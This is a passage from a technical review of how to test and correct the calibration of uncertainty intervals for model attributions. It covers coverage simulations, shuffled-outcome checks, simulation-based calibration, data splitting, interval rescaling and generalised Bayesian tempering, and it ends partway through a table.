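Most tests of attributions are smaller, and readers have to work out the error for themselves. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, constructed frequentist confidence intervals for a global version of conditional Shapley values. It measures how much each feature helps to explain the variation in a model's predictions. The function was linear and known, so exact values were available. Gnasso simulated 60 datasets of 500 observations at each of four correlations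 between the first two features, and found this coverage for the 95% intervals:

| Correlation between features 1 and 2 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 4, unrelated to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% | 97% |

With 60 datasets, the standard error for a perfect procedure is 2.8 points, so values from 90% to 98% are all compatible with 95%. The 87% would occur by chance about once in a hundred tests, so one such value among twelve entries is not alarming. The 78%, 73% and 68% are far too low to be due to chance.

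The intervals for the correlated features fail because the estimated standard error is smaller than the real variation between datasets. Gnasso found that larger samples did not fix this, even though the estimates converged to the right values. Averaging coverage over all the features would have made the failure look mild. If the other three features had 95% coverage at a correlation of 0.9, the average for all five would be 85%.

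### Effects that exist and effects that do not

As in the earlier model with 100 features, average coverage can be high even when the intervals cover the few real effects poorly. If the intervals for 90 absent effects always contain zero and the intervals for ten real effects contain the true value half the time, average coverage is 95%.

Single-number summaries of a calibration curve can hide errors in the same way. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) uses the signed area between the curve and the diagonal, which is zero for a calibrated procedure and positive for a conservative one. The area can also be zero if the curve is above the diagonal at some levels and below it at others. *RECAP* averages the absolute deviation from the nominal level across its twelve settings, so opposite errors cannot cancel, and reports the contributions of undercoverage and overcoverage separately.

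*LUCID* measures a feature's local importance by replacing its value with others that are plausible given the other features, and averaging the squared change in the prediction. The paper tests its credible intervals in five simulated settings where the exact importance is known. It excludes inputs where the feature has no influence, because the method recovers an importance of zero exactly there, which makes those cases trivially easy to cover.

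In four of the settings, the 95% intervals covered between 95.6% and 99.4% of the remaining values. In the fifth, coverage was slightly too low, mainly because of inputs in the sparse tails of the data. The true importance in that setting is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, so the feature matters most in those tails. The test is easier than explaining an unknown function, because the researchers fixed the prediction function in advance and only the distribution of the features was uncertain.

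*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* gives a more detailed breakdown. Its method chooses experiments that screen many factors in a few runs. Each factor has a high and a low setting, and the outcome is a sum of main effects, pairwise interactions and noise. The spike-and-slab prior draws inactive effects from a narrow distribution around zero (the spike) and active effects from a much wider one (the slab). An interaction can be active only if both of its factors are.

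The researchers drew true effects from this prior, used the method to select experiments, and formed intervals from 200 posterior draws. They did this 100 times in every setting for each of five separately trained versions of the method. Each group in the table contains at least about 10,000 intervals. The last column is calculated from the published figures, with the two groups weighted by the share of effects that the prior makes active.

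| Simulated problem | Inactive effects, 95% intervals | Active effects, 95% intervals | All effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 factors, 4 to 16 runs, strong signal | 97.8% | 77.5% | 94% |
| 10 to 26 factors, 16 runs, weak signal | 99.7% | 85.0% | 94% |
| 8 factors, 6 to 24 runs, strong signal | 98.2% | 89.3% | 94% |
| Interactions among the same 8 factors | 96.8% | 75.3% | 94% |

The overall averages are close to the 95% that theory predicts when true effects come from the prior. They fall a percentage point short because, with only 200 draws, the range between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, as most software computes them, contains a new independent draw about 94% of the time. The researchers also compared their sampler with an exact calculation for four factors and found no detectable difference.

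The intervals miss up to a quarter of the active effects even though there is nothing wrong with the posterior. As in the normal-prior example, a prior that puts most effects near zero makes the intervals cover inactive effects more often than their stated level and active ones less often. More experiments reduce the problem. Coverage for active interactions rose from 63% with 6 runs to 85% with 24.

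Coverage depends heavily on whether the method identifies an active factor. The 95% intervals had 92% to 93% coverage for active factors that it identified, but coverage was as low as 57% in one setting for those it missed. The intervals for missed factors consist mostly of draws from the spike, and they reach the true effect only if the factor is active in enough of the draws.

Weak signals cause the intervals to miss true effects too often, even for factors that the method identifies. In the two strong-signal problems, 50% intervals contained 48% of the correctly identified main effects, but in the weak-signal problem they contained only 38%. The prior shrinks the estimates towards zero, so the middle half of the posterior often lies between zero and the true value. A 95% interval is usually wide enough to include the true value despite the shrinkage, so testing only at the 95% level would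 hardly have revealed the problem.

This test also favored the method, because the simulated effects followed its prior and the effects of real factors may not.

### Word effects with exact answers

Brom and Weigang chose effects that they could calculate exactly, so they did not need simulated outcomes. They studied typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Software might use one to route a customer's message to the right department. Laya is a family of such models with publicly available weights. Jev is a commercial model available only through an online interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals.

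Brom and Weigang divided each text into at most eight units, each a word or a short run of words. They then ran the model on every combination of units, at most 256 in total. Let $y(S)$ be the log-odds of the chosen option when only the units in $S$ remain, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The effect of removing unit $i$ from the full text $N$ is

$$W_i = y(N) - y(N \setminus \{i\})$$

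This is an occlusion difference. The second quantity, $E_i$, is the unit's Shapley value for the same log-odds. Running the model on every combination gives both exactly. The true effect is therefore the attribution of one fixed model, and errors in its training are irrelevant.

Rounding probabilities to two decimals loses much of the information about these effects. A reported 0.50 could be anything from 0.495 to 0.505, which is a range of only 0.04 in log-odds, while the range for a reported 0.99 is 1.1. A reported 1.00 shows only that the log-odds are above 5.3. If removing a word lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.996, the log-odds fall by 3.7, but both probabilities round to 1.00. In Portuguese, 84% of the texts contained at least one unit whose removal left the rounded probability at 1.00.

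To get credible intervals from rounded probabilities, Brom and Weigang fitted a Bayesian regression with a term for each unit and each pair of units:

$$y(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i + \sum_{\substack{i<k\\ i,k \in S}} \gamma_{ik} + \varepsilon$$

The regression treats each rounded probability as a range of possible values. $W_i$ is $\beta_i$ plus all the pair terms that involve unit $i$, while $E_i$ includes only half of each pair term. The exact effects for Jev are unknown, so the researchers rounded Laya's probabilities the same way and compared the resulting intervals with Laya's exact effects. They decided in advance that the 90% intervals would pass if coverage was reliably at least 85%.

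| Effect and method, 90% intervals | Portuguese | English |
|---|---|---|
| $W$, Bayesian regression | 58.8% | 55.4% |
| $E$, Bayesian regression | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| $E$, unbiased KernelSHAP | 59.2% | 63.2% |
| BayesSHAP, probabilities | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| BayesSHAP, log-odds | 24.2% | 22.8% |

Every method's intervals covered the known effects less often than they should have, and the shortfalls are too large to be due to chance. The test scored one unit from each of about 1,000 texts per language, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points.

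To find the cause, Brom and Weigang drew artificial effects from the regression's own prior. Coverage was 90.3%, so the software was working correctly. Coverage was still 88.3% when half of the reported probabilities were 1.00. When they used effects fitted to real texts, with no interactions beyond pairs, coverage dropped to 81%. For texts with a reported probability of 1.00, it was 72% to 74%.

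They conclude that coverage falls short because rounding limits what the data can reveal. Their own checks suggest, more specifically, that rounding does little harm unless the prior is wrong. Where the data show only that the log-odds exceed 5.3, the intervals depend heavily on the prior, which evidently describes the real effects poorly. Rounding to 1.00 doesn't explain the whole shortfall, however, because the intervals for $W$ had only 60% to 68% coverage even for texts whose reported probability was below 1.00.

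A second experiment used unrounded probabilities. The researchers fitted the same regression to 256 randomly chosen word combinations, then tested it on combinations it had not seen. Its 90% intervals for the model's output covered 92.1% and 89.4% of these cases in the two languages, but its intervals for $W$ covered only 48.5% and 58.5% of the true effects.

Calibrated predictions did not guarantee calibrated effects here. An analyst who checked only the held-out predictions would have concluded that the regression was well calibrated, even though about half of its intervals for word effects missed the true values.

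The misfit term $\varepsilon$ probably explains much of the difference. A prediction interval for a new combination has to allow for $\varepsilon$. The interval for $W_i$ is based only on the coefficients, but the exact effect also includes the difference between two misfits, one for the full text and one for the text without the unit. If, for example, each misfit is independent and has the same standard deviation as the posterior for the coefficients' contribution to $W_i$, the standard deviation of the error is $\sqrt3$ times what the interval assumes, and the coverage of a 90% interval falls to 66%. Random combinations also tend to leave out many words, so the full text may lie at the edge of the data used to fit the regression.

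Two published methods for estimating uncertainty in Shapley values did no better. The unbiased version of KernelSHAP from *Improving KernelSHAP* had about 90% coverage with unrounded probabilities, so rounding clearly caused its low coverage. The method treats each rounded answer as exact, and more queries cannot correct the resulting error. The Bayesian regression's intervals contained the true value more often than KernelSHAP's in English, but the difference in Portuguese was too small to be conclusive.

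BayesSHAP did much worse than in Slack and colleagues' own test, which used unrounded probabilities. When most rounded probabilities are 1.00, a linear formula fits them almost perfectly, which makes BayesSHAP's intervals narrower. Some of the misses may therefore be very small on the probability scale, though they can be large on the log-odds scale.

Even when probabilities are rounded, the lowest and highest log-odds consistent with two readings give strict limits on $W_i$ without a prior. Brom and Weigang found no finite limit in either direction for 58% to 67% of Jev's units, but in 60% to 70% of decisions they could be certain that removing at least one particular unit would lower the log-odds. They could identify the most important unit in only 17% to 21% of decisions.

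### Reading many intervals together

So far, coverage has referred to one interval at a time. An explanation usually contains many, and people compare them with one another. If 20 independent intervals each have 95% coverage, the probability that all 20 contain their true values is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

If the errors are independent, a reader who assumes that every bar in a chart of 20 features is right will be wrong in nearly two out of three datasets. All 20 bars are more likely to be right if the errors are positively related, since the misses then tend to fall in the same datasets, but 95% coverage for each interval does not guarantee 95% coverage for all of them together.

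The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of intervals. With 20 features, each interval needs 99.75% coverage, which makes a normal interval 54% wider. All 20 then contain their true values at least 95% of the time, however their errors are related. Gnasso applied the correction to tests of eight predictors of concrete strength, and all eight remained significant. The correction works only if each interval has its stated coverage, so it would not fix the intervals with 68% coverage in Gnasso's simulations. Levels as high as 99.75% also depend on the tails of the posterior, which a few hundred draws describe poorly.

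Researchers often report only the features whose intervals exclude zero, and these intervals can miss the true effect much more often than the full set does. Suppose 90 features have no effect and ten have an effect of 3. Each estimate has a standard error of 1, and each interval extends 1.96 on either side, so its coverage is 95% whatever the true effect. On average, the intervals exclude zero for 4.5 of the features without an effect, and all of these miss the true effect. They also exclude zero for 8.5 of the ten features with an effect, and 8.3 of these contain it. Researchers would therefore report 13 intervals on average, of which only about 63% contain the true effect.

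The real effects that pass the filter also look too large on average, because the interval is more likely to exclude zero when the effect is overestimated. For a true effect of 1, the interval excludes zero in 17% of datasets, and in those datasets it contains the true effect only 84% of the time.

A Bayesian interval avoids this problem if the prior and likelihood are correct and the posterior is exact. As in the table of simulated effects and datasets, 95% of the true effects paired with a given dataset fall inside the interval. Selecting intervals based on the data only selects among datasets, so the selected intervals still have 95% coverage on average. The prior corrects for the selection by pulling large estimates towards zero. If the prior does not match the actual distribution of effects, 95% coverage is no longer guaranteed.

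*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* reports coverage of 92% to 93% for factors that the method declared active and that really were active. A user knows only which factors were declared active, so the relevant figure is the coverage for all of them, including false discoveries. That figure should be close to the nominal level in the simulation, where the prior is correct. With real data, it also depends on how well the prior describes the factors in the experiment.

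## How can calibration be checked on real data?

A coverage test checks how often intervals contain the true effect, which an analyst with a single real dataset doesn't know. The analyst can compare the model's predictions with held-out outcomes, but noise in the outcomes can hide large errors in the attributions. The other checks either create an effect of known size or compare intervals and estimates with one another.

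### Shuffled outcomes

An effect of zero is the easiest to create, because an analyst only has to shuffle the outcomes among the rows of a dataset. No feature then has any effect, and no two features interact. After retraining the model on the shuffled data, the analyst can count the intervals that exclude zero, all of which are false alarms.

Cui and colleagues shuffled each of three real datasets 500 times. They counted an interaction as a false alarm if its average score, plus or minus two standard deviations, excluded zero. Their measure averages the mixed derivative within clusters of inputs. They compared a single cluster, the 9 to 15 clusters they chose for each dataset, and a separate cluster for every input.

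| False alarms | One cluster | 9 to 15 clusters | One cluster per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Bicycle rentals | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21.0% |
| Energy use of buildings | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

All the true effects are zero here, so coverage is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. With one cluster per input, the intervals for the housing data almost never contained the true effect. The middle column is approximately correct, as Cui and colleagues describe it, for two of the datasets. For the housing data, its false-alarm rate is 9.7%, nearly twice the expected rate, and 500 repetitions are enough to rule out chance. The nine housing features form 36 pairs, so at this rate an analyst would find an average of about 3.5 interactions in a dataset that has none.

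A low false-alarm rate shows only that coverage is good when the true effect is zero. In the earlier normal-prior example, the intervals exclude zero in just 0.6% of datasets when there is no effect, but they have 41% coverage when the effect is 3. Any model that pulls its estimates towards zero will have a lower false-alarm rate on shuffled data.

Shuffling also removes the features' separate effects, which can cause false interactions. Suppose the harvest depends only on the square of the rainfall at the farm, $x_1^2$. The neighbour's gauge, $x_2$, gives almost the same readings, so $x_1 x_2$ fits the harvests nearly as well, and a network might learn an interaction between the gauges. In the shuffled data, rainfall has no effect that could produce this false interaction.

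Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2022), in *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning*, found that this matters in practice. They used shuffled data to estimate how large a network's interaction scores become when there is no interaction, so that they could judge which scores were significant. In simulations with strong separate effects, ordinary shuffling made these reference scores much too small, and most of the absent interactions appeared significant. Their solution is to train a second network, $\hat m$, that can represent only separate effects, and to shuffle what it leaves unexplained:

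$$y_i^* = \hat m(x_i) + r_{\pi(i)}, \qquad r_i = y_i - \hat m(x_i)$$

where $\pi$ is a random reordering of the rows. The new outcomes keep the estimated separate effects but contain no interactions. With this procedure, the test correctly rejected most absent interactions. It assumes that $\hat m$ describes the separate effects well and that the residuals are equally variable everywhere. If the noise is larger for some inputs than for others, shuffling the residuals destroys that pattern.

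### Adding a known effect

Cui and colleagues added three artificial interactions to the real, unshuffled outcomes, one at a time and at several strengths: a product, an exponential and a ratio of two features. They scored ranks rather than coverage because the size of any interaction already in the real outcomes was unknown.

For some attributions, analysts can get around that problem by looking at the change. Gradients, occlusion differences, Shapley values and the four-corner interaction effect are all linear in the function. If $f$ is the data-generating function and $h$ is the added effect, then

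$$\phi(f + h) = \phi(f) + \phi(h)$$

After refitting, the centre of the interval should move by $\phi(h)$, whatever the original effect was. In the normal-prior example, adding an effect of 2 moves the centre by only 1, which shows how strongly the prior shrinks the estimates. In the agronomist's trial, the same addition moves it by 1.92. The comparison doesn't work for measures that take absolute values, because $|a + c| - |a|$ depends on $a$.

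The check cannot detect an error that is the same before and after the addition, because the error cancels. In the earlier example, the straight line fitted to $x^2$ has a slope of 1, while the true gradient at $x = 0.1$ is 0.2. Adding $2x$ to the outcomes raises both by exactly 2, so the error stays at 0.8 and goes undetected.

### Simulation-based calibration

If the true effects come from the model's own prior, an exact posterior has the right coverage on average. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turn this fact into a test of the computation. Their theorem holds for any single number computed from the model's parameters, so an analyst can apply it to an attribution:

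1. Draw a function from the prior and compute its attribution $\phi^*$ at the input of interest.
2. Use that function and the model's noise distribution to simulate outcomes for the real inputs.
3. Fit the model to the simulated outcomes, draw $L$ functions from the posterior and compute their attributions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_L$.
4. Record the rank of $\phi^*$, which is the number of draws below it.
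5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posterior is exact, $\phi^*$ and the $L$ draws all follow the same distribution given the simulated data. Each rank from 0 to $L$ is then equally likely, so the histogram should be flat. With $L = 99$, for example, 90 of the 100 possible ranks put $\phi^*$ between the 5th-smallest and 95th-smallest draws, so this interval has 90% coverage. A flat histogram implies correct coverage at the other levels too.

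The shape of the histogram helps identify the error. If the intervals are too narrow, $\phi^*$ often falls outside nearly all the draws, and the histogram has a U shape. Intervals that are too wide give a hump in the middle, and bias tilts the histogram to one side. Talts and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a simple linear regression. A standard sampling method passed, but automatic variational inference gave badly biased posteriors for the regression slope. Each simulation requires a new fit, which takes a lot of computation for neural networks, but a few simulations are enough to find gross errors.

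Passing simulation-based calibration does not guarantee that the posterior is correct. An analyst who reports the prior as the posterior, whatever the data, still gets a flat histogram. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed that the test can detect this mistake if the ranked quantity also depends on the data, although many researchers had believed it never could. The paper recommends ranking the likelihood of the simulated outcomes. An attribution at a fixed input depends only on the function, so analysts should rank the likelihood as well.

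The test is also a weak check on effects that the prior rarely produces. Intervals for the absolute slope in flag colour have 0% coverage when the true slope is zero, but the histogram is still flat because a normal prior almost never produces that case. Shuffling the outcomes would reveal the problem.

Most importantly, the outcomes come from the model, not from the world. Talts and colleagues stress that the test checks only the computation. If the real noise in the agronomist's trial is three times the assumed level, the histogram is still flat because the simulations use the assumed level, but the intervals from real harvests contain the true effect only about half the time. A real example is Brom and Weigang's regression, whose intervals were calibrated for word effects drawn from its prior but not for those in real texts.

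### Starting from the posterior

A prior over network weights produces many functions that look nothing like the one that generated the data, so most simulations may cover irrelevant cases. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) focuses the test on the dataset at hand. The analyst first fits the model to the real data and draws a function from the posterior, then uses that function to simulate a new dataset and fits the model again to the real and simulated data together. The rank of the first function's attribution among attributions from the second posterior should again be uniform, because the first posterior serves as the prior for the simulated data.

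The difference appears in a model of 50 groups with five observations each. Two mathematically equivalent ways to program the model both passed the original test in 500 simulations. When the test instead started from a dataset with large differences between groups and little noise, one version failed, and the other failed when the differences were small and the noise was high. The original test missed both problems because it averaged over so many easy datasets.

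In another experiment, neural networks approximated the posteriors of two models of human decision-making. Both networks passed the original test, but on two real datasets the posterior version of the test showed severe errors in one parameter of the second model.

The check can also detect an approximate posterior that is too narrow. In the rain gauge example, the 95% intervals from variational inference have only 22% coverage. In the posterior version of the test, about 30% of the intervals would contain the slope that generated the simulated data. This figure differs from the real coverage partly because the second fit uses twice as much data, but it is far enough below 95% to show clearly that the intervals are too narrow. If the doubling is a concern, Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using only part of the real data in the first fit.

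They call passing the check necessary but not sufficient for trusting the posterior. The simulated outcomes still follow the model's assumptions, so the check would again fail to detect the agronomist's wrong noise level.

### Real features, simulated outcomes

Semi-synthetic data combine real features with simulated outcomes. The features keep their correlations, gaps and outliers, and the analyst chooses a function to generate the outcomes, which doesn't have to come from the model being tested. The analyst can then measure coverage with the standard five-step test.

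The method is common in research on how a treatment's effect varies between people. *SurvHTE-Bench* (2026) includes ten semi-synthetic datasets, nine of them based on 36 measurements from intensive-care patients, because purely synthetic features may not resemble real ones. *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (2022) uses the method to test attributions. It randomly selects which real features change the effect of a treatment, simulates the outcomes and checks whether those features receive the largest attributions.

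The choice of outcome function can change how methods compare. Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues simulated traits from real genotypes in the UK Biobank, a large health database, using different kinds of gene interaction. Their neural network detected more interactions than simpler, traditional methods when genes interacted in complicated ways, such as when the trait depended on the larger of two genes' effects. The traditional methods did as well or better when the interactions were plain products of single genetic variants.

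Coverage depends on the outcome function in the same way. Suppose an analyst simulates outcomes to test a straight-line model's intervals for the gradient at $x = 0.1$. Coverage is 95% if the outcomes are simulated from $f(x) = x$, but falls to zero in large samples if they are simulated from $f(x) = x^2$. The analyst can't tell from either result what coverage would be for the real outcomes without knowing which function is closer to reality.

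*Synth-Validation* (2017) reduces this freedom by fixing only the effect of interest and fitting everything else to the observed data. The agronomist could set the interaction between fertiliser and irrigation to 0, 0.5 or 1 tonne, fit the rest of the outcome distribution to the real harvests, and measure coverage in each case. But the fitted part also needs a model, and *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021) warns that such benchmarks would favour the methods most similar to the one that generated the data. For example, if a neural network generates the outcomes, another neural network has an advantage. It is therefore better to report coverage for several outcome functions, including some that the model being tested can't represent.

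### Splitting the data

Analysts can check calibration without simulation by splitting the data at random into two halves, fitting the model to each and comparing the results. Both halves come from the same data-generating function, so the intervals have the same target. If the intervals are calibrated, about 83% of the 95% intervals from one half should contain the estimate from the other. The figure is lower than 95% because the other estimate has its own error.

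Let the estimates $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ be independent and normal, each centred on the true effect with standard deviation $s$. Their difference has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s$, so

$$P\big(|\hat\phi_2 - \hat\phi_1| \le 1.96\,s\big) = P\Big(|Z| \le \frac{1.96}{\sqrt2}\Big) \approx 83.4\%$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Cheng, Li and Liu (2018), in *Limited Usefulness of Capture Procedure and Capture Percentage for Evaluating Reproducibility*, criticise a project that repeated cancer experiments for expecting 95%. They also simulated samples of unequal size. When the interval came from a sample twice as large as the other, it contained the other estimate about 73% of the time. When the sample was four times as large, the figure was about 60%. The larger sample gives a narrower interval, but the estimate from the smaller sample is still noisy.

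A prediction interval avoids these changing benchmarks by including both errors:

$$\hat\phi_1 \pm 1.96\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$$

In 50,000 simulated pairs of studies, *Prediction Interval* found that 95.2% of such intervals contained the second study's estimate, compared with 89.7% of ordinary confidence intervals. (Some of this literature uses "coverage" for the share of intervals that contain another study's estimate. According to *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, the term applies when the interval comes from the replication and the estimate from the original study.)

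Splitting the data in half is a good way to detect intervals that leave out the error from the training data. Suppose the slopes fitted to each half vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an explainer reports only its own sampling error, which is 0.15 with 16 queries. Its 95% intervals would contain the other half's estimate 59% of the time, compared with 83% for intervals that included both sources of error. With 10,000 queries, the explainer's intervals would be much narrower and would contain the other half's estimate only 3% of the time.

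A bias that both halves share cancels when the analyst compares them. If each estimate is too low by $b$, then

$$(\theta - b + \varepsilon_1) - (\theta - b + \varepsilon_2) = \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$$

where $\theta$ is the true effect and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the random errors. The normal-prior example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose each half provides an estimate with standard error 1 and the true effect is 3. The prior pulls both posterior means to about 1.5. Shrinkage also halves their random errors, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.71, while each interval extends 1.39 on either side. The interval from one half therefore contains the other's posterior mean exactly 95% of the time, but it contains the true effect only 41% of the time.

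The check also needs many comparisons. Cheng and colleagues simulated pairs of studies with different true effects. When the effects differed by 0.2 standard deviations, intervals still contained the other estimate about 75% of the time. Distinguishing 75% from 83% takes roughly 80 independent comparisons. One split provides only one comparison per feature, and errors are often related across features. Splitting the same data again does not add independent evidence. The check also tests intervals computed from half the data, which are wider than those the analyst will report.

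Checking results on a second dataset from another source is a stricter test. Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues found nine gene interactions for cholesterol in the UK Biobank that replicated in FINRISK, an independent Finnish dataset. The way the UK Biobank recruits participants is therefore unlikely to explain these interactions. The replication is evidence that the interactions exist, but it does not show that intervals for their size have the right coverage. A bias built into the method would affect the results from both datasets.

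### New draws from the same method

Chen and colleagues tested whether bands of attributions contain new draws from the method that produced them. For each voltage signal, they drew 40 networks using either dropout or a Laplace approximation. They made a band from the attributions of 20 networks and counted how often it contained the attributions of the other 20. With an ensemble of five networks, they used the range of attributions from four to predict those of the fifth.

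| Band | New draws inside | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 50% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Dropout, 90% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Laplace, 50% | 44.6% | 47.0% |
| Laplace, 90% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Ensemble, range of four networks | 60.1% | 60.0% |

The expected rates are below the nominal levels because there are only 20 draws. A 90% band runs from just below the second-smallest draw to just above the second-largest, and a new draw falls outside it about 18% of the time. With four networks, the fifth is equally likely to rank in any of five places, three of which are inside their range.

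Close agreement with the expected rates shows that the new draws behave like the old ones and that the software computes the bands correctly, but not that the draws resemble the exact posterior. Chen and colleagues' bound for averages has one term for error in the approximate posterior and another for the limited number of draws. Self-coverage provides no information about the first term. Estimating it requires a reference that the analyst lacks, such as attributions from the exact posterior.

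Suppose the true attribution of a feature is zero, but every network in the sample has learned to rely on it and scores it between 0.4 and 0.5. New networks trained the same way will also score it in that range, so the band will contain their scores at the expected rate even though it excludes the true value. If all the networks are identical, the band is a single point and contains every new score.

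### Overlap with known signal regions

Chen and colleagues also had partial knowledge of the right answer. Their voltage signals were synthetic, so they knew when each disturbance began and ended. For a disturbance lasting $L$ time points, they selected the $L$ points with the highest attributions and divided the number of points in both sets by the number in either. A score of 1 means that the sets are identical. In eight of the 15 types of disturbance, the disturbance fills nearly the whole signal, so almost any explanation scores close to 1. The other seven are more informative:

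| Explanation | Overlap with the disturbance | Share of attribution inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.257 | 17.3% |
| Ensemble | 0.299 | 14.7% |
| Laplace | 0.257 | 16.5% |
| Dropout | 0.252 | 18.4% |

Averaging over the ensemble improved the overlap by 0.042, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.035 to 0.049. The Laplace approximation and dropout made little difference. Dropout matched its expected self-coverage almost exactly, yet it had the lowest overlap of the four, so agreement between draws did not indicate whether they highlighted the right part of the signal.

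The ranking depends on the measure and the disturbance. Dropout placed the largest share of its attribution inside the disturbance, and the ensemble placed the smallest. The ensemble raised the overlap from 0.005 to 0.104 for impulsive transients, which are very brief spikes, but lowered it from 0.112 to 0.105 for interruptions. Low scores for brief events may also reflect the attribution method, which hides 60 time points at once and can't precisely locate anything much shorter.

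Noise in the signal mattered much more than the choice between these methods. When Chen and colleagues added strong noise, the ensemble's overlap for the seven types fell by 0.104, and its average heatmaps correlated at only 0.11 with those for the clean signals. In their related study of the Laplace approximation, the sampled attributions also varied more under added noise. Bands should widen when an explanation is less reliable, but the study did not establish whether they widened by the right amount.

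We can't answer that question from overlap either, because the location of a disturbance doesn't determine the correct attribution at each time point. A band could be in the right place but have entirely the wrong height. A low overlap score also doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, since a network may recognise a fault partly from the undisturbed signal around it.

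## Can intervals that miss too often be corrected?

The simplest remedy for intervals that miss too often is to widen them, but an analyst who can't count the misses doesn't know by how much. Every correction therefore needs a substitute for the unknown true effects, such as simulated outcomes or an estimate of how much the result would vary between datasets. The substitute determines which errors the correction can fix.

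### Widening by a fixed factor

Balci, van de Wiel and Hoogland (2026), in *B-SLIM*, widened intervals for a treatment's effect on individual children. This effect is formally an occlusion difference. They used a semi-synthetic benchmark that gives the same 747 children 100 different sets of simulated outcomes. B-SLIM is a Bayesian model that predicts the outcome without treatment using many small decision trees, and the treatment effect using a linear formula with pairwise interactions. They compared it with Bayesian Causal Forests, which uses trees for both.

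If $m$ is the posterior mean and the original 95% interval runs from $l$ to $u$, the rescaled interval is

$$\big[\,m + c\,(l - m),\;\; m + c\,(u - m)\,\big]$$

For each dataset, they chose the smallest $c$ that gave at least 95% coverage across the other 99, then tested it on the one left out.

| Model | Original coverage | Factor $c$ | New coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-SLIM | 93.0% | 1.105 | 95.0% | 5.04 → 5.56 |
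| Bayesian Causal Forests | 91.4% | 1.186 | 95.0% | 4.55 → 5.40 |

The factor works well here because the datasets share the same children, the same treatment assignments and the same kind of outcome formula. Real outcomes may follow a different pattern and need a different factor. Even within the benchmark, one factor doesn't suit every dataset. B-SLIM's original coverage was 96% in the quarter of datasets where the effect varied least between children, and 88% in the quarter where it varied most. If the errors are roughly normal, a factor of 1.105 raises these figures to about 98% and 91%.

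Widening the intervals by a fixed factor helps even less when the model cannot represent the effect. In another simulation, the treatment effect followed a steep S-shaped curve, and B-SLIM's coverage fell from 90% with 250 people to 39% with 3,000. In the larger sample, the intervals extended 0.29 either side of their centre, while the typical error was 0.45. A factor of 1.105 would extend them to only 0.32.

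Widening is also an inefficient way to correct an interval that is centred in the wrong place. In the earlier normal-prior example, the interval extends 1.39 on either side of the posterior mean and has 41% coverage for a true effect of 3. Raising that coverage to 95% requires widening the interval by a factor of 1.68, so that it extends 2.32 on either side. This is wider than an ordinary confidence interval centred on the unshrunken estimate, which extends 1.96 on either side and has 95% coverage for every true effect. The widened interval's coverage still drops to 74% for a true effect of 4.

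Rescaling keeps the posterior mean but changes how much posterior probability the interval holds. If B-SLIM's posterior is normal, the rescaled interval labeled 95% holds 97% of the probability. Balci and colleagues therefore call the new intervals empirically calibrated, but not necessarily 95% credible intervals.

The factor is also specific to one kind of effect. B-SLIM provides Shapley values for the treatment effect as well, and their intervals might need a different factor. *Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2026) reports a correction that worked for regression slopes but not for the intercept. It raised the slopes' coverage from between 85% and 91% to about 95%, but when extended to the intercept it gave only 47% coverage with 500 observations, so the intercept needed a further correction.

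### Changing the weight of the data

Tempering changes the posterior itself. It multiplies the log-likelihood by a weight $\omega$, and a weight below 1 makes the data count for less, which usually widens the posterior. A generalised posterior replaces the negative log-likelihood with any loss $L_n(\theta)$, averaged over the $n$ observations:

$$q(\theta \mid D) \propto \exp\{-\omega\, n\, L_n(\theta)\}\; p(\theta)$$

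In the agronomist's trial, let the loss be half the squared error. Setting $\omega = 1$ gives the original posterior, which is based on a noise standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, the right weight is 1/9, the inverse of the noise variance. The 95% interval then widens from 0.78 to 2.05 tonnes. The agronomist could estimate this variance from the scatter of the harvests without knowing the true effect of fertiliser.

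Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference*, apply the idea to the average effect of a treatment in a population. They put the prior directly on this effect and don't model the whole process that produced the data. For each person they calculate a rough estimate of the treatment effect:

$$\hat Y = \hat m_1(x) - \hat m_0(x) + \left(\frac{a}{\hat e(x)} - \frac{1-a}{1-\hat e(x)}\right)\big(y - \hat m_a(x)\big)$$

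Here $a$ is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_0$ are predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and $\hat e$ is the estimated probability of treatment. The first two terms give the predicted effect, and the last term corrects it using the model's error on the observed outcome. The loss is half the average squared distance between these estimates and $\theta$.

Javurek and colleagues either set $\omega$ to one divided by the variance of $\hat Y$ or use a bootstrap to estimate how much the average of $\hat Y$ would vary between datasets. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals in nine simulated settings, each with 500 datasets of 1,000 people. One setting has limited overlap, meaning some kinds of people almost always or almost never receive the treatment.

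| Choice of $\omega$ | Eight settings, average | Limited overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 49.4% | 12.8% |
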